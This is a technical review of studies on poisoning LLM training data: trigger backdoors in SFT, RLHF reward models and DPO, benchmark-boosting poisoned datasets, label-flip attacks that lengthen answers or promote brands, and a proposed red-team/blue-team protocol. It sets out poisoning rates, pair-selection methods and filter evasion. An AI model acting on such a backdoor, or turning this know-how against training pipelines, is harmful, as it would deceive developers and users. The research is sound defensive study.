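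Most stealth scores are above 98%, but they overstate how well the attack is hidden. When a topic's normal frequency is close to zero, a small difference in percentage points can be a very large relative change. For example, Phi-2 scored 93% for immigration, although the poisoned model mentioned immigration in about 7% of answers without the trigger, compared with about 0.1% for the clean version. The trigger raised the rate only to about 9%, so the attack had mostly given the model a constant bias.

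#### Model size and the amount of poison

Fu and colleagues found that larger models were not consistently more resistant to poisoning. In content injection, average attack success rose from 8% for the smallest Qwen-2.5 model to 78% for the 14-billion-parameter version, then fell to 54% at 32 billion. The larger of the two Yi-1.5 models was safer, though both were highly resistant.

In alignment deterioration, the larger Qwen-2.5 models lost more points, but their clean twins also scored higher. Helpfulness fell by 36 points in the smallest model and 53 points in the 14-billion-parameter one, which is 78% and 82% of their clean twins' scores. Model size therefore made little difference to the share of helpfulness lost.

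To see how harm grows with the poisoning rate, Fu and colleagues varied the rate from 0.01% to 5% in content injection. They fitted a log-linear relationship, in which the logarithm of the target's frequency $f$ rises in a straight line with the rate $r$. For Llama-3-8b and Tesla, the fit is:

$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

Each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency of mentions by about 4.2. The formula gives 6 mentions in 10,000 answers with no poison, 7 with 0.1% poison, and about 450 with 3%.

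Fu and colleagues take the fits as a sign that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model. But this fit suggests that very small amounts have little effect and that the effect grows steeply at larger amounts. The straight line also can't hold over the whole range they tested, because their fit for Llama-3-8b and Trump gives a frequency above 100% once the poisoning rate passes 2.7%.

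#### Changing the trigger

The choice of trigger affected the results as much as the choice of model. With Tesla as the target, attack success on Llama-3-8b ranged from 5% to 97% across eight triggers. Qwen-1.5-14b was more vulnerable than Llama-3-8b with most triggers but less vulnerable with two. The main results use a single trigger, so a model that did well may not be robust in general.

Inputs outside the poisoned data also triggered some backdoors. Six paraphrases of the main trigger lowered Llama-3-8b's helpfulness by 2 to 19 points, compared with 48 for the original wording. Another experiment used a date as the trigger. The researchers poisoned examples labelled 2024 and 2025 and left those labelled 2022 and 2023 clean. Llama-3-8b's helpfulness score was about 63 for every year from 2020 to 2023 and about 27 for the two poisoned years. It was also low for 2026 and 2027, at 28 and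 32, although neither year appeared in training.

Fu and colleagues call this a proof of concept for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and pursues other aims once deployed. That is a lot to read into the result, because the attacker had labelled examples on both sides of the boundary and the model extended the pattern to later years. A test that checks only the trained trigger can understate how widely a backdoor applies.

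Attack success also doesn't measure side effects, such as less helpful answers. GPT-4o-mini compared answers from two versions of Qwen-1.5-14b with the preferred answers in the dataset. It judged the clean model's answers more helpful 58% of the time, compared with 26% for the model trained to mention Trump.

### Poisoned data that raises benchmark scores

In all these experiments, the poison is already in the training data. An attacker who publishes a dataset must first persuade a developer to use it, for example by offering data that raises a benchmark score. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (October 2026), Wu, Hong and colleagues tested whether the same data could both raise a score and plant a backdoor. Their attack, BenchDoor, succeeds only if it does both.

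They tried it on three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), TweetEval (judging the sentiment of tweets) and FalseReject (answering harmless requests that sound risky). They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B, in five scenarios. In three of these scenarios, the developer trains on the benchmark's own test questions, a form of cheating that inflates scores. The table gives the range of results across all benchmarks and both models.

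| What the attacker controls | What the developer trains on | Benchmark gain, in points | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | That data | 2.3–37.3 | 91.7–100% |
| Test questions | The test questions | 19.4–53.2 | 87.3–100% |
| Test questions | Paraphrases of them | 19.2–42.8 | 94.3–100% |
| Test questions | Paraphrases, with close copies removed | 17.5–42.1 | 90.3–100% |
| Training data and test questions, with a shared cue in both | The training data | 14.8–46.8 | 82.3–100% |

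Scores rose in all 30 combinations. This is not very surprising, because training on relevant examples usually raises a score, and training on the test questions almost always does. In the first scenario, the gain comes from the honest majority of the data, and Wu and colleagues found that it shrank as they added poison. They compared the trained models with baselines that had not seen the benchmark data, so the results don't show how much more a clean version of the same dataset would have helped. They do show that the poisoned data still raises scores enough to be attractive.

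The ASRs in the table may also include behaviour the baselines already had. On MMLU, the backdoor makes the model choose the first option, and the test uses only questions where that option is wrong. Even without the backdoor, a model that answers 61% of questions correctly and spreads its errors evenly would choose the first option about 13% of the time. On FalseReject, the backdoor makes the model refuse harmless requests on certain topics, and the baselines' low scores suggest that they already refused many such requests. Wu and colleagues define a measure that subtracts the baseline's ASR, but their main results give only the ASR after training. With ASRs this close to 100%, subtracting the baseline would probably not change the conclusion for MMLU, though it could matter more for FalseReject.

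The poisoning rates were 5% for MMLU, 10% for TweetEval and 2% for FalseReject. The 2% is a share of all 13,300 training examples, most of which are for general instruction-following. All 266 poisoned examples were among the 1,300 written for the FalseReject task, so the attacker controlled about a fifth of those.

Two existing filters, one for unnatural text and one for examples that are hard for the model to learn, caught almost none of the poison. The second filter scored poisoned examples as less suspicious than clean ones so consistently that reversing it would have separated the two almost perfectly. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that filtering in the opposite direction may help, so the filters' failure is weak evidence that BenchDoor is hard to detect.

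The study ran each configuration only once and did not examine whether real developers would adopt the data. A variant that used DPO instead of SFT had an attack success rate of at most 30%.

### Repeated rounds of attack and defence

A standard poisoning test runs a fixed attack against a pipeline with few or no defences, but a real attacker may study the defences and adapt. In its January 2026 note, Forethought proposes research in rounds, in which a red team poisons a model and a blue team tries to detect the poisoning. The red team wins if its model escapes detection and misbehaves once deployed.

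The blue team first sets up the best data filters and model audits it knows of, and freezes them. The red team then looks for the most dangerous attack that gets past them. If it fails, the researchers give it more abilities until it succeeds. They might let it insert large amounts of data at any point in training, test repeated attempts against the frozen defence, or inspect the model's weights partway through.

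When an attack works, the researchers hold it fixed while the blue team improves the defence. If the blue team can reliably win again, the next round begins. If it can't, the researchers give it extra powers in small steps, such as keeping the details of its filters secret, and record which ones were necessary.

This procedure would show how much power an attacker needs to beat a particular defence, and which extra security measure would offset that power. It cannot show that a defence is safe, because a red team that fails may lack skill or time. A blue team could also end up with a defence that works only against this red team's habits. Forethought's ideal result is a set of defensive techniques that also work against new attacks. Its note proposes the method but reports no results.

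The blue team's starting position depends on how well a company protects its systems. Forethought distinguishes three cases:

| | Audits the finished model | Prevents anyone from swapping a deployed model | Keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan B | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plan C | Yes | No | No |

Under Plan A, the blue team can filter the data before training and go back to the records afterwards. The note suggests that the red team start with a relatively easy attack, a password that removes the model's safety limits.

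Under Plan B, the blue team must find the problem in the model itself. The red team can try to give the model a hidden loyalty that a password activates, and the blue team may need advantages to make up for this, such as more computing power or the last move. The blue team could, for example, plant several passwords of its own and then train the model to stop responding to them, in the hope that this also removes the red team's password.

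Under Plan C, an attacker can replace the model after the audit, and better machine-learning techniques can't prevent that. Research can at most demonstrate the danger and so encourage companies to improve their security.

Forethought would put about 55% of new research effort into Plan B, 40% into Plan A and 5% into Plan C. It thinks Plan A is the better long-term solution and that companies will more likely than not have adopted it by the time these attacks could be catastrophic. Plan B gets the larger share because it is what companies would probably have if very advanced AI arrived within a few years. The author chose the percentages by judgement and gives no calculation for them.

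### Limits that most tests share

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small open models. Wu and colleagues used models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, Sanderson and colleagues went up to 8 billion, and Rando and Tramèr up to 13 billion. A partial exception is Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older commercial model, through OpenAI's public service. The Fu and Wu teams trained their models with LoRA, which saves compute by updating only a small set of added weights. Training all the weights might give different results.

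Rando and Tramèr, Sanderson and colleagues, and Fu and colleagues all used Anthropic's preference dataset, so their matching results are less independent than they might seem. The answers in that dataset came from models other than the ones being trained. An attacker inside a live project could choose prompts to suit the model in training, and Rando and Tramèr note that the attack might then develop differently.

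Most preference-training experiments make only one pass over the data, so they may understate the danger. At a poisoning rate of 3%, Rando and Tramèr's attack failed after one pass of PPO and succeeded, though less strongly, after two. But more training doesn't always help the attacker. When Fu and colleagues trained the resistant Yi-1.5-9b for up to five passes, mentions of the target still rose by less than 10 percentage points.

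Tests usually omit quality checks, which makes attacks look easier. Rando and Tramèr assume that nobody screens the labels. A company that had a second person label a sample of each annotator's pairs might notice someone who disagreed with colleagues unusually often, particularly if the disagreements all involved the same odd word.

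## Poisoned preference labels in reward models and reinforcement learning

In RLHF, a false preference label can change what the policy writes only by first changing the reward model's scores. Changing the scores takes far less poisoned data than changing the policy's output.

### Why a trigger makes false labels cheap

Suppose many annotators compare the same two answers and 90% of them prefer the harmless one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the loss is lowest when the harmless answer scores $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$ higher than the harmful one. An attacker then flips 5% of the labels at random, without a trigger. The share of labels favouring the harmless answer falls to 86%, and the best margin falls to $\log(0.86/0.14) = 1.82$, so the harmless answer still scores well above the harmful one. The attacker would have to flip half the labels to bring the margin to zero.

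Suppose the attacker adds a rare trigger to the same 5% of prompts before flipping their labels. Only 10% of the labels on prompts with the trigger then favour the harmless answer, so the best margin on those prompts is −2.20. It would be the same at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, because no clean example contains the trigger and so none contradicts the poisoned ones. The margin on ordinary prompts stays at 2.20. The attacker therefore only needs to supply enough examples for the reward model to learn to reverse its preference when the trigger appears.

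Some minimum number of examples is still necessary. The reward model uses the same weights for all prompts, and early in training it scores a prompt with the trigger much like the same prompt without it. The clean labels therefore influence both scores until the network learns to treat the trigger as a separate signal.

Experiments with untriggered flips support this. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) flipped 5% of the labels in a public safety dataset, chosen at random from the pairs where annotators had preferred the shorter answer. The reward model's accuracy at identifying the safer answer fell from 69.92% to 69.86%. Rando and Tramèr used a trigger and did far more damage at a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

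### How much poison the reward model needs

Rando and Tramèr poisoned the harmlessness part of Anthropic's preference dataset, which has roughly 42,500 pairs. They trained LLaMA-2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters with SFT on the preferred answers, then added an output layer that returns a score and trained them as reward models. The table gives the share of about 2,200 test pairs in which the reward model scored the human-preferred answer higher.

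| Poisoning rate (pairs) | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% (212) | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% (about 425) | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% (about 1,280) | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% (about 1,700) | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% (about 2,130) | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
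| 10% (4,253) | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

Without the trigger, the 7B reward model is right on about 74% of pairs, so it would score about 26% with the trigger if it reversed every judgement. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the reversal is nearly complete, which explains why doubling the rate has so little further effect. At 0.5%, accuracy is far below normal but only slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. When the trigger is present, those 212 poisoned pairs mostly stop the reward model from telling harmful answers from harmless ones, but they don't yet make it consistently favour the harmful ones.

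The larger reward model was no harder to poison, though Rando and Tramèr caution that two sizes are too few to settle the question. The choice of trigger also made little difference. All six others they tried, from a single token to a long made-up word, worked.

They also tried poisoning only conversations about murder. With 0.5% poison, accuracy under the trigger was 54.4%, so this attack was weaker than random poisoning. With 1%, it was stronger, lowering accuracy to 36.3%, and with 5% the two were about equal. The test pairs covered all kinds of harm, so the reversal had generalized well beyond the one topic the reward model had seen with the trigger.

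### How much poison the policy needs

Rando and Tramèr then used the 7B reward models to train policies of both sizes with PPO. With a clean reward model, PPO made the answers substantially more harmless than SFT alone had. With poisoned reward models, the backdoor emerged at a poisoning rate of 5% and grew stronger at 10% in both policy sizes. The 5% threshold is approximate because they compared scores rather than counting successful attacks. In the published samples, models trained with 4% poison still declined harmful requests that included the trigger. At 5% they often complied, though some of the 7B model's answers were only rambling text.

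They then varied the attack on the 7B policy at a poisoning rate of 3%, where the standard version fails:

- **A second pass of PPO.** This rescued the attack, but it remained weaker than with 5% poison and one pass, although the policy saw more prompts with the trigger (about 2,550 instead of 2,130). Rando and Tramèr infer that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts that the policy sees. However, the reward model trained on 5% poison was also much more thoroughly reversed, so the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.
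- **A single topic.** Poisoning only the most harmful conversations about murder was enough for a backdoor on that topic. Unlike the reward model, the policy extended the behaviour only slightly to other kinds of harm.
- **Training for helpfulness as well.** Rando and Tramèr suspected that a policy trained only to be harmless might learn to avoid answering altogether, which would hide the backdoor. Adding the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset made no difference.

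To find out whether PPO was responsible for spreading the backdoor to new prompts, Rando and Tramèr also trained 7B models with SFT alone on the datasets with 5% and 10% poison. These models did not acquire a backdoor that worked on unseen prompts and topics. The researchers conclude that RLHF is what makes the backdoor generalize.

That conclusion probably holds only for their dataset. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 2% of their refusal examples and got an ASR above 90% after SFT alone. Their poisoned examples replaced an explicit refusal with a harmful answer, whereas the less harmless answer in an Anthropic pair is often only slightly worse than the other.

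Rando and Tramèr's main experiments also used the poisoned pairs for SFT, so each policy had already trained on some of the attacker's preferred answers before PPO began. They say in a footnote that they did this for simplicity and that the attack also works with clean SFT data.

### Why the policy changes less than the reward model

Part of the explanation lies in the KL penalty. The formula for the best policy under this penalty, $\pi^*$, takes only a few steps to derive. For a single prompt $x$, PPO's objective is

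$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Since $r$ equals $\beta \log \exp(r/\beta)$, the two sums combine into one:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}$$

The terms in the denominator are positive but don't add up to 1. Dividing each by their sum, $Z(x)$, turns them into a probability distribution:

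$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Only the second term depends on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

As an illustration, suppose that the starting policy gives a harmful answer to 1% of prompts with the trigger. The poisoned reward model scores every harmful answer 2 points above every harmless one, and $\beta$ is 1. The odds of a harmful answer are then multiplied by $e^2 = 7.4$, and its probability rises to

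$$\frac{0.01 \times 7.4}{0.01 \times 7.4 + 0.99} \approx 7\%$$

This reward model gets every comparison wrong when the trigger is present, yet the best policy for it still gives a harmless answer 93% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for other values, again with $\beta = 1$, and all of these figures are calculated rather than measured.

| Starting probability of the attacker's behaviour | Score advantage of 2 | Score advantage of 4 | Score advantage of 6 |
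|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.07% | 0.5% | 4% |
| 1% | 7% | 36% | 80% |
| 20% | 65% | 93% | 99% |

The protection depends heavily on $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, an advantage of 2 multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by $e^{20}$, almost 500 million, so an answer that started at 1% becomes nearly certain. Rando and Tramèr had to tune $\beta$ and other settings because their pipeline easily degenerated into useless text. Their 5% threshold might therefore have been different with other settings.

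The formula also describes a perfectly trained policy, and PPO can fall well short of that because it learns only from answers the policy writes. If the policy starts with a harmful answer to 1% of prompts with the trigger, one pass over 212 such prompts will initially give PPO about two harmful answers to reinforce, while one pass over 2,130 will give it about 21. As Rando and Tramèr explain, extra poison helps the attacker in two ways, by widening the gaps between the scores and by putting more prompts with the trigger into reinforcement learning. This may be why the backdoor appeared in the policy only at 5% poisoning, although the 7B reward model's accuracy under the trigger was almost as low at 4% poisoning.

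Rando and Tramèr hypothesize instead that RLHF tolerates the noise from honest disagreement between annotators, and that this tolerance also makes it resilient to poisoning. Taken at face value, this implies that the reward model should be robust, but it was the part that failed.

Label noise could still matter by keeping the score gaps small. The simulated attacker swapped the dataset's existing labels, so the poisoned pairs kept the honest annotators' disagreements. If 75% of annotators prefer the harmless answer in a pair, flipping their labels gives the harmful answer a score advantage of only $\log 3 \approx 1.1$, which triples its odds when $\beta$ is 1. A real attacker who always chose the more harmful answer would produce more consistent labels and might need fewer of them.

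DPO is generally more sensitive to flipped labels, but it can show a similar gap. Wu and colleagues used DPO to train models on preference data that was 10% poisoned. The models learned to give the poisoned answers a higher probability than the alternatives, but this only partly carried over to the answers they generated.

### Making answers longer

Wang and colleagues object that real annotators can usually rank answers but not edit prompts, and that a rare trigger word is easy to spot in the data. Their attack, RankPoison, only flips labels. It is meant to make the model's answers longer, which would cost users more because commercial providers commonly charge by the token. The answers should also stay harmless, so that safety tests don't reveal the attack.

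The RankPoison experiments used LLaMA-7B, trained with SFT and then PPO on the harmlessness labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of about 330,000 preference pairs. RankPoison starts with the pairs in which annotators preferred the shorter answer, excludes those whose labels matter most for safety, and flips the labels of those with the largest difference in length. The main experiment flipped 5% of the labels, or about 16,500.

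| | Average answer length | Answers longer than the clean twin's | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 63 tokens | – | 7.4% |
| Random flips | 74 tokens | 57% | 13.7% |
| RankPoison | 86 tokens | 73% | 9.9% |

RankPoison lengthened the answers by about a third and did less damage to safety than randomly flipping labels to favour longer answers. Neither method worked with 1% of the data poisoned, and Wang and colleagues put the minimum for RankPoison at 3%. Its effect weakened above 5%, which they attribute to having fewer suitable pairs to choose from.

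Carefully selecting which labels to flip requires access to the whole dataset, which an annotator would not normally have. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a worst case. Their random flips are closer to what an annotator could do, although even these came only from pairs where the longer answer was originally the rejected one.

The results were similar with LLaMA-13B. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, RankPoison made 69% of answers longer, while random label flips did not change the average length. RankPoison barely worked on OPT-6.7B, an older model, making only 50% of answers longer. Even without poisoning, that model gave harmful answers to 41% of prompts, so Wang and colleagues considered it a poor basis for the test.

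They also tried removing the 5% of training pairs with the highest loss. Answers were still longer than the clean twin's on 65% of prompts, and the share of harmful answers rose to 12%. This is to be expected, because RankPoison tends to select pairs that a clean reward model scores almost equally, and flipping the label on such a pair adds little to the loss.

#### A common word as the trigger

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues flipped labels only for prompts that contained a common question word. The reward model learned the distinction well. It scored the longer answer higher in 65% of test pairs with the word, up from 33%, while the share for pairs without the word stayed at 44%.

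The policy learned the distinction much less clearly. Its answers became 24% longer with the word and 14% longer without it. The share of harmful answers to prompts without the word also rose from 8.5% to 14.3%, an increase that an ordinary safety test might well detect.

A common trigger is harder to find in the data than a rare one, but it lacks much of the rare trigger's advantage because many clean pairs also contain it. The question word appears in less than a quarter of the dataset, so the attacker had to flip more than a fifth of the pairs that contained it.

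### Promoting a brand or a cause

*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studied an attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset to make a model mention a particular company, group or organisation positively or negatively. It tested 24 attacks without a secret trigger, one for each combination of six targets (including Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees), two sentiments and two datasets.

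The attacker adds new pairs to an existing dataset. Most include an answer that closely resembles the original preferred answer but also mentions the target. Baumgärtner and colleagues added 3,500 pairs to 349,000 comparisons of Reddit replies (a poisoning rate of 1%) and 2,000 pairs to the 44,000 in Anthropic's helpfulness data (4.6%). They also used some of the poisoned answers for SFT, where these made up 5.1% of the Reddit examples and 2.3% of the Anthropic ones, so the 1% figure understates the attacker's influence on the Reddit data.

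They used Best-of-N, a simpler method, instead of PPO. The policy writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring one. They ran three rounds, with an 11-billion-parameter policy and a 3-billion-parameter reward model, both from the FLAN-T5 family.

On the Anthropic data, the poisoned reward models scored an answer with the target above the original preferred answer in 88% of test pairs, compared with 22% for a clean reward model. On the Reddit data, the figures were 90% and 65%, so even the clean reward model tended to score the attacker's answers higher. Accuracy on the ordinary pairs stayed at about 72% on both datasets.

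Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if mentions of the target with the intended sentiment kept increasing and reached at least 10% after three rounds. Eighteen of the 24 attacks succeeded. On Anthropic's data, positive mentions of Coca-Cola rose from 8% after SFT to 56%, 97% and almost 100% over three rounds. All six positive attacks on that dataset, and four of the six on the Reddit data, reached at least 95%. Negative attacks were less successful, and in five of them mentions remained at 3% or below.

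These figures somewhat overstate the attack's success, because Baumgärtner and colleagues counted the answer that the poisoned reward model ranked highest, not a single answer from the policy. They also note that a model that praises Coca-Cola in reply to almost every question would be easy to catch, and suggest that an attacker might limit the mentions to certain prompts.

To test how much the attack depended on the reward model, they had a clean reward model choose among the poisoned policy's answers. It seldom picked an answer containing the target until most of the available answers contained it. They therefore recommend taking the SFT data and the reward model's data from different sources. They did not retrain the policy on the clean reward model's choices, so the experiment suggests that this defence would help but doesn't measure how much.

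### Why other goals took less poison

| | Poison that affected the policy | Goal | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | 5% of pairs (about 2,130) | Comply with any harmful request when the trigger is present | PPO |
| Wang and colleagues | 3% of pairs (about 9,900) | Longer answers | PPO |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | 1% (3,500) or 4.6% (2,000) of pairs, plus poisoned SFT data | Praise or criticise a target | Best-of-N |

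Rando and Tramèr's attack needed fewer poisoned pairs than RankPoison and about as many as Best-of-Venom on Anthropic's data. The other two attacks poisoned a smaller percentage of their data partly because their datasets were larger.

The attackers' goals also differ in how often the policy already meets them before reinforcement learning begins. Every policy writes some answers that are longer than others, so PPO always has longer ones to reinforce. RankPoison changed the policy merely by removing the reward model's preference for short answers. The poisoned reward model scored the longer answer higher in only 50% of test pairs, up from 42% for the clean one.

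In Best-of-Venom, the poisoned SFT data taught the policy to mention the target before the reward model was used. The attack succeeded whenever the policy produced the desired mentions more than 5.3% of the time after SFT. At that rate, a set of 32 answers has about an 82% chance of including at least one such mention, compared with only 15% at a rate of 0.5%. Baumgärtner and colleagues conclude that an attacker who can poison only the reward model would probably need a target that the clean policy already mentions at least 5.3% of the time. This threshold comes from 24 attacks on one policy, so it would probably differ in other settings.

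A low starting frequency does not always prevent an attack from working. Wang and colleagues also used RankPoison to make the model write exclamation marks, and flipping 5% of the labels raised the frequency of exclamation marks from 1.7% to 76%. If these figures were the probabilities of an answer with an exclamation mark, the odds would have risen almost 190-fold, which by the formula for $\pi^*$ requires a score advantage of about $5.2\beta$. An exclamation mark is easy for a reward model to recognise and easy for a policy to add to an otherwise normal answer.

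Rando and Tramèr, by contrast, try to make the model comply with harmful requests, a behaviour that the rest of the dataset trains it to avoid. Honest labels in a safety dataset penalise such compliance but seldom concern Coca-Cola or punctuation.

Best-of-N may also have made the attacker's task easier. One round can multiply the frequency of a rare behaviour by up to 32, and the next round starts from the resulting model, whereas PPO's KL penalty always measures the distance from the original reference model. Baumgärtner and colleagues expect PPO to be vulnerable too but did not test it.

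### Tests on newer models

These three attacks are now mainly of historical interest because they used models from 2022 and 2023. The closest thing to a replication is the June 2026 study by Sanderson and colleagues, who flipped labels in the same part of Anthropic's dataset and trained Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3. Their SFT examples came from other datasets, so they could poison the preference data while leaving the SFT data clean. When they did this with the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, poisoning 5% of the preference data gave an ASR near zero after PPO.

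This conflicts with Rando and Tramèr's claim, in a footnote, that their attack doesn't need poisoned SFT data. Differences in the starting models may explain the disagreement. Sanderson and colleagues included refusals in SFT, so their policy probably produced very few harmful answers for PPO to reinforce. The smallest Qwen3 was also their most resistant model, so its result may not apply to larger ones.

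*GREAT* (2025) examines whether an RLHF backdoor can respond to triggers that were absent from the poisoned data. RankPoison and Best-of-Venom appear to have no comparable replication on newer models. Rando and Tramèr released their poisoned reward models and policies for further study, and a later public contest challenged entrants to find the triggers for universal backdoors like theirs.

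## Poisoned preference labels in direct preference optimization

DPO has no separate reward model, so a false label acts directly on the policy. One comparison suggests that an attacker needs 0.5% of the data to poison DPO and at least 4% to poison PPO, but the two figures come from quite different attacks.

### What a flipped pair does to the policy

The gradient of the DPO loss for a single pair is

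$$\nabla_\theta L = -\beta\,\underbrace{\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_l)-s_\theta(x,y_w)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Training moves the parameters against this gradient, which makes the answer marked as better more probable relative to the other. The weight scales each pair's contribution to the gradient. It starts at 0.5 for every pair, when the policy equals the reference. It then falls towards 0 for pairs that the policy ranks as labelled and rises towards 1 for pairs that it ranks the other way.

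As in reward-model training, a flipped label produces a larger gradient than a correct one once the model has learned to rank the two answers correctly. When the better answer's implicit reward is 4 higher than the worse answer's, one flipped label offsets about 55 correct ones.

The weights of an honest and a flipped label on the same pair always add to 1, so flipping a label changes the gradient by $\beta$ times the bracketed vector, however confident the policy is. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study this for log-linear policies, a simplified model in which fixed features of each answer determine its probability. The vector then stays constant during training, so an attacker can calculate the gradient change in advance, whereas in a real network the vector changes as the network learns. Yang and colleagues find a similar identity for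 linear reward models, so this weakness is not specific to DPO.

The identity also gives a minimum number of flips. If $G$ is the gradient of the clean loss at the policy the attacker wants, then

$$\text{number of flips} \;\ge\; \frac{\lVert G\rVert}{2\beta}$$

when no answer's feature vector is longer than 1. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a $G$ of length 40, the attacker needs at least 200 flips. $G$ adds up the contributions of all the clean pairs, so it usually grows with the dataset when the attacker wants behaviour that honest labels oppose. A backdoor largely avoids this resistance because the clean pairs don't contain the trigger.

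Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* that a lower $\beta$ made DPO easier to poison, since it lets the policy move further from the reference. A lower $\beta$ shrinks the poisoned pairs' contribution to $G$, but it also shrinks the clean pairs' contribution, so the formula does not imply that a low $\beta$ protects the model.

### Choosing which pairs to poison

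Pathmanathan and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on the harmlessness part of Anthropic's preference dataset, the same set of about 42,537 pairs that Rando and Tramèr used. In their backdoor attack, they added a trigger to some prompts and swapped the preference labels for those prompts. In their other attack, they only swapped labels, to make the model more harmful on all prompts.

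They compared random selection of the poisoned pairs with three methods that use a copy of the model trained on clean data:

- **DPO score.** They ranked pairs by how strongly the clean copy favoured the better answer, and poisoned those at the top.
- **Gradient projection.** They chose pairs whose gradients pointed most strongly in the average direction of the dataset.
- **Diversity.** They took a large set of pairs with high DPO scores, grouped the prompts by meaning, and drew evenly from the groups.

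Choosing which examples to poison by their DPO score worked best. Gradient projection beat random selection, and spreading the poison across topics did not clearly improve the attack.

To measure the backdoor, the researchers collected answers to 200 test prompts with and without the trigger. A clean reward model scored how much more harmful the answers became when the trigger was present. The table gives the average difference after five passes over the data.

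| Poisoning rate | Llama 2, random | Llama 2, DPO score | Mistral, random | Mistral, DPO score | Gemma, random | Gemma, DPO score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (212 pairs) | 0.08 | 2.46 | 0.14 | 1.62 | −0.12 | 2.49 |
| 1% | 0.36 | 2.95 | 0.58 | 4.57 | 1.80 | 5.00 |
| 4% | 3.02 | 5.55 | 3.01 | 6.22 | 5.25 | 5.98 |
| 5% | 4.26 | 5.80 | 3.57 | 6.85 | 6.27 | 7.23 |

Poisoning 0.5% of the pairs has almost no effect on any of the three models when the pairs are chosen at random, but has a noticeable effect on all three when they are selected for their high DPO scores. This is likely because many pairs in this dataset contain two answers of similar quality, so flipping their labels teaches the model little. Pairs with a high DPO score probably contain a clearly harmless answer and a clearly harmful one.

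The attack without a trigger was much harder. On Mistral, flipping the 25% of labels selected by DPO score had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random. Flipping half the labels at random leaves no consistent preference to learn, so the selected quarter may contain much of the dataset's useful signal. Pathmanathan and colleagues consider 25% impractical for a real attacker.

To compute the DPO score, an attacker also needs the dataset and a clean-trained copy of the model, which a publisher or an insider might have but an ordinary annotator would not. A substitute model may not be enough, since Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5% of pairs by score, and Llama 2 shared almost none with either. The researchers suggest that attackers could exploit such overlap, but they did not test whether poison chosen for one model works on another.

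### Is 0.5% for DPO comparable with 4% for PPO?

The PPO figure comes from Rando and Tramèr, whose dataset and base model (Llama 2 7B) also appear in the DPO experiments. Both teams scored answers with a clean reward model. In other respects the figures are not comparable:

| | DPO figure | PPO figure |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pairs | Chosen with a clean-trained copy of the model | Chosen at random |
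| Passes over the data | Two to five | One for the main result |
| Evidence of success | Average harmfulness similar to that from 4–5% random poison | A visible difference between answers with and without the trigger |

The selection method is the biggest difference. When Pathmanathan and colleagues chose pairs at random, DPO also needed roughly 4% to 5%, and they conclude that it was no more vulnerable to random poisoning than PPO. They also trained PPO and DPO models with 10% random poison and the same $\beta$, giving DPO a second pass to make up for PPO's separate reward-model training, and got similar results. However, 10% is well above what either method needs, so this test could easily miss a difference at lower rates.

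The 0.5% figure depends on the model and the length of training. GPT-4 also rated the answers, on a scale from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). For Llama 2 after five passes, 0.5% selected poison gave an average of 3.42, almost the same as the 3.43 from 4% random poison. After two passes, it gave 2.09, compared with 1.99 for 0.5% random poison. On Mistral and Gemma, 0.5% selected poison had only about half the effect of 4% random poison, even after five passes. On all three models, 1% selected poison roughly matched or exceeded 4% random poison, so a fourfold reduction in the poison needed is a safer estimate than an eightfold one.

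The PPO threshold is also uncertain. Pathmanathan and colleagues give it as 3–4%, at least 4%, and 4–5% in different places. In Rando and Tramèr's results, the backdoor appeared at about 5% after one pass of PPO, and a weaker version appeared at 3% after two passes.

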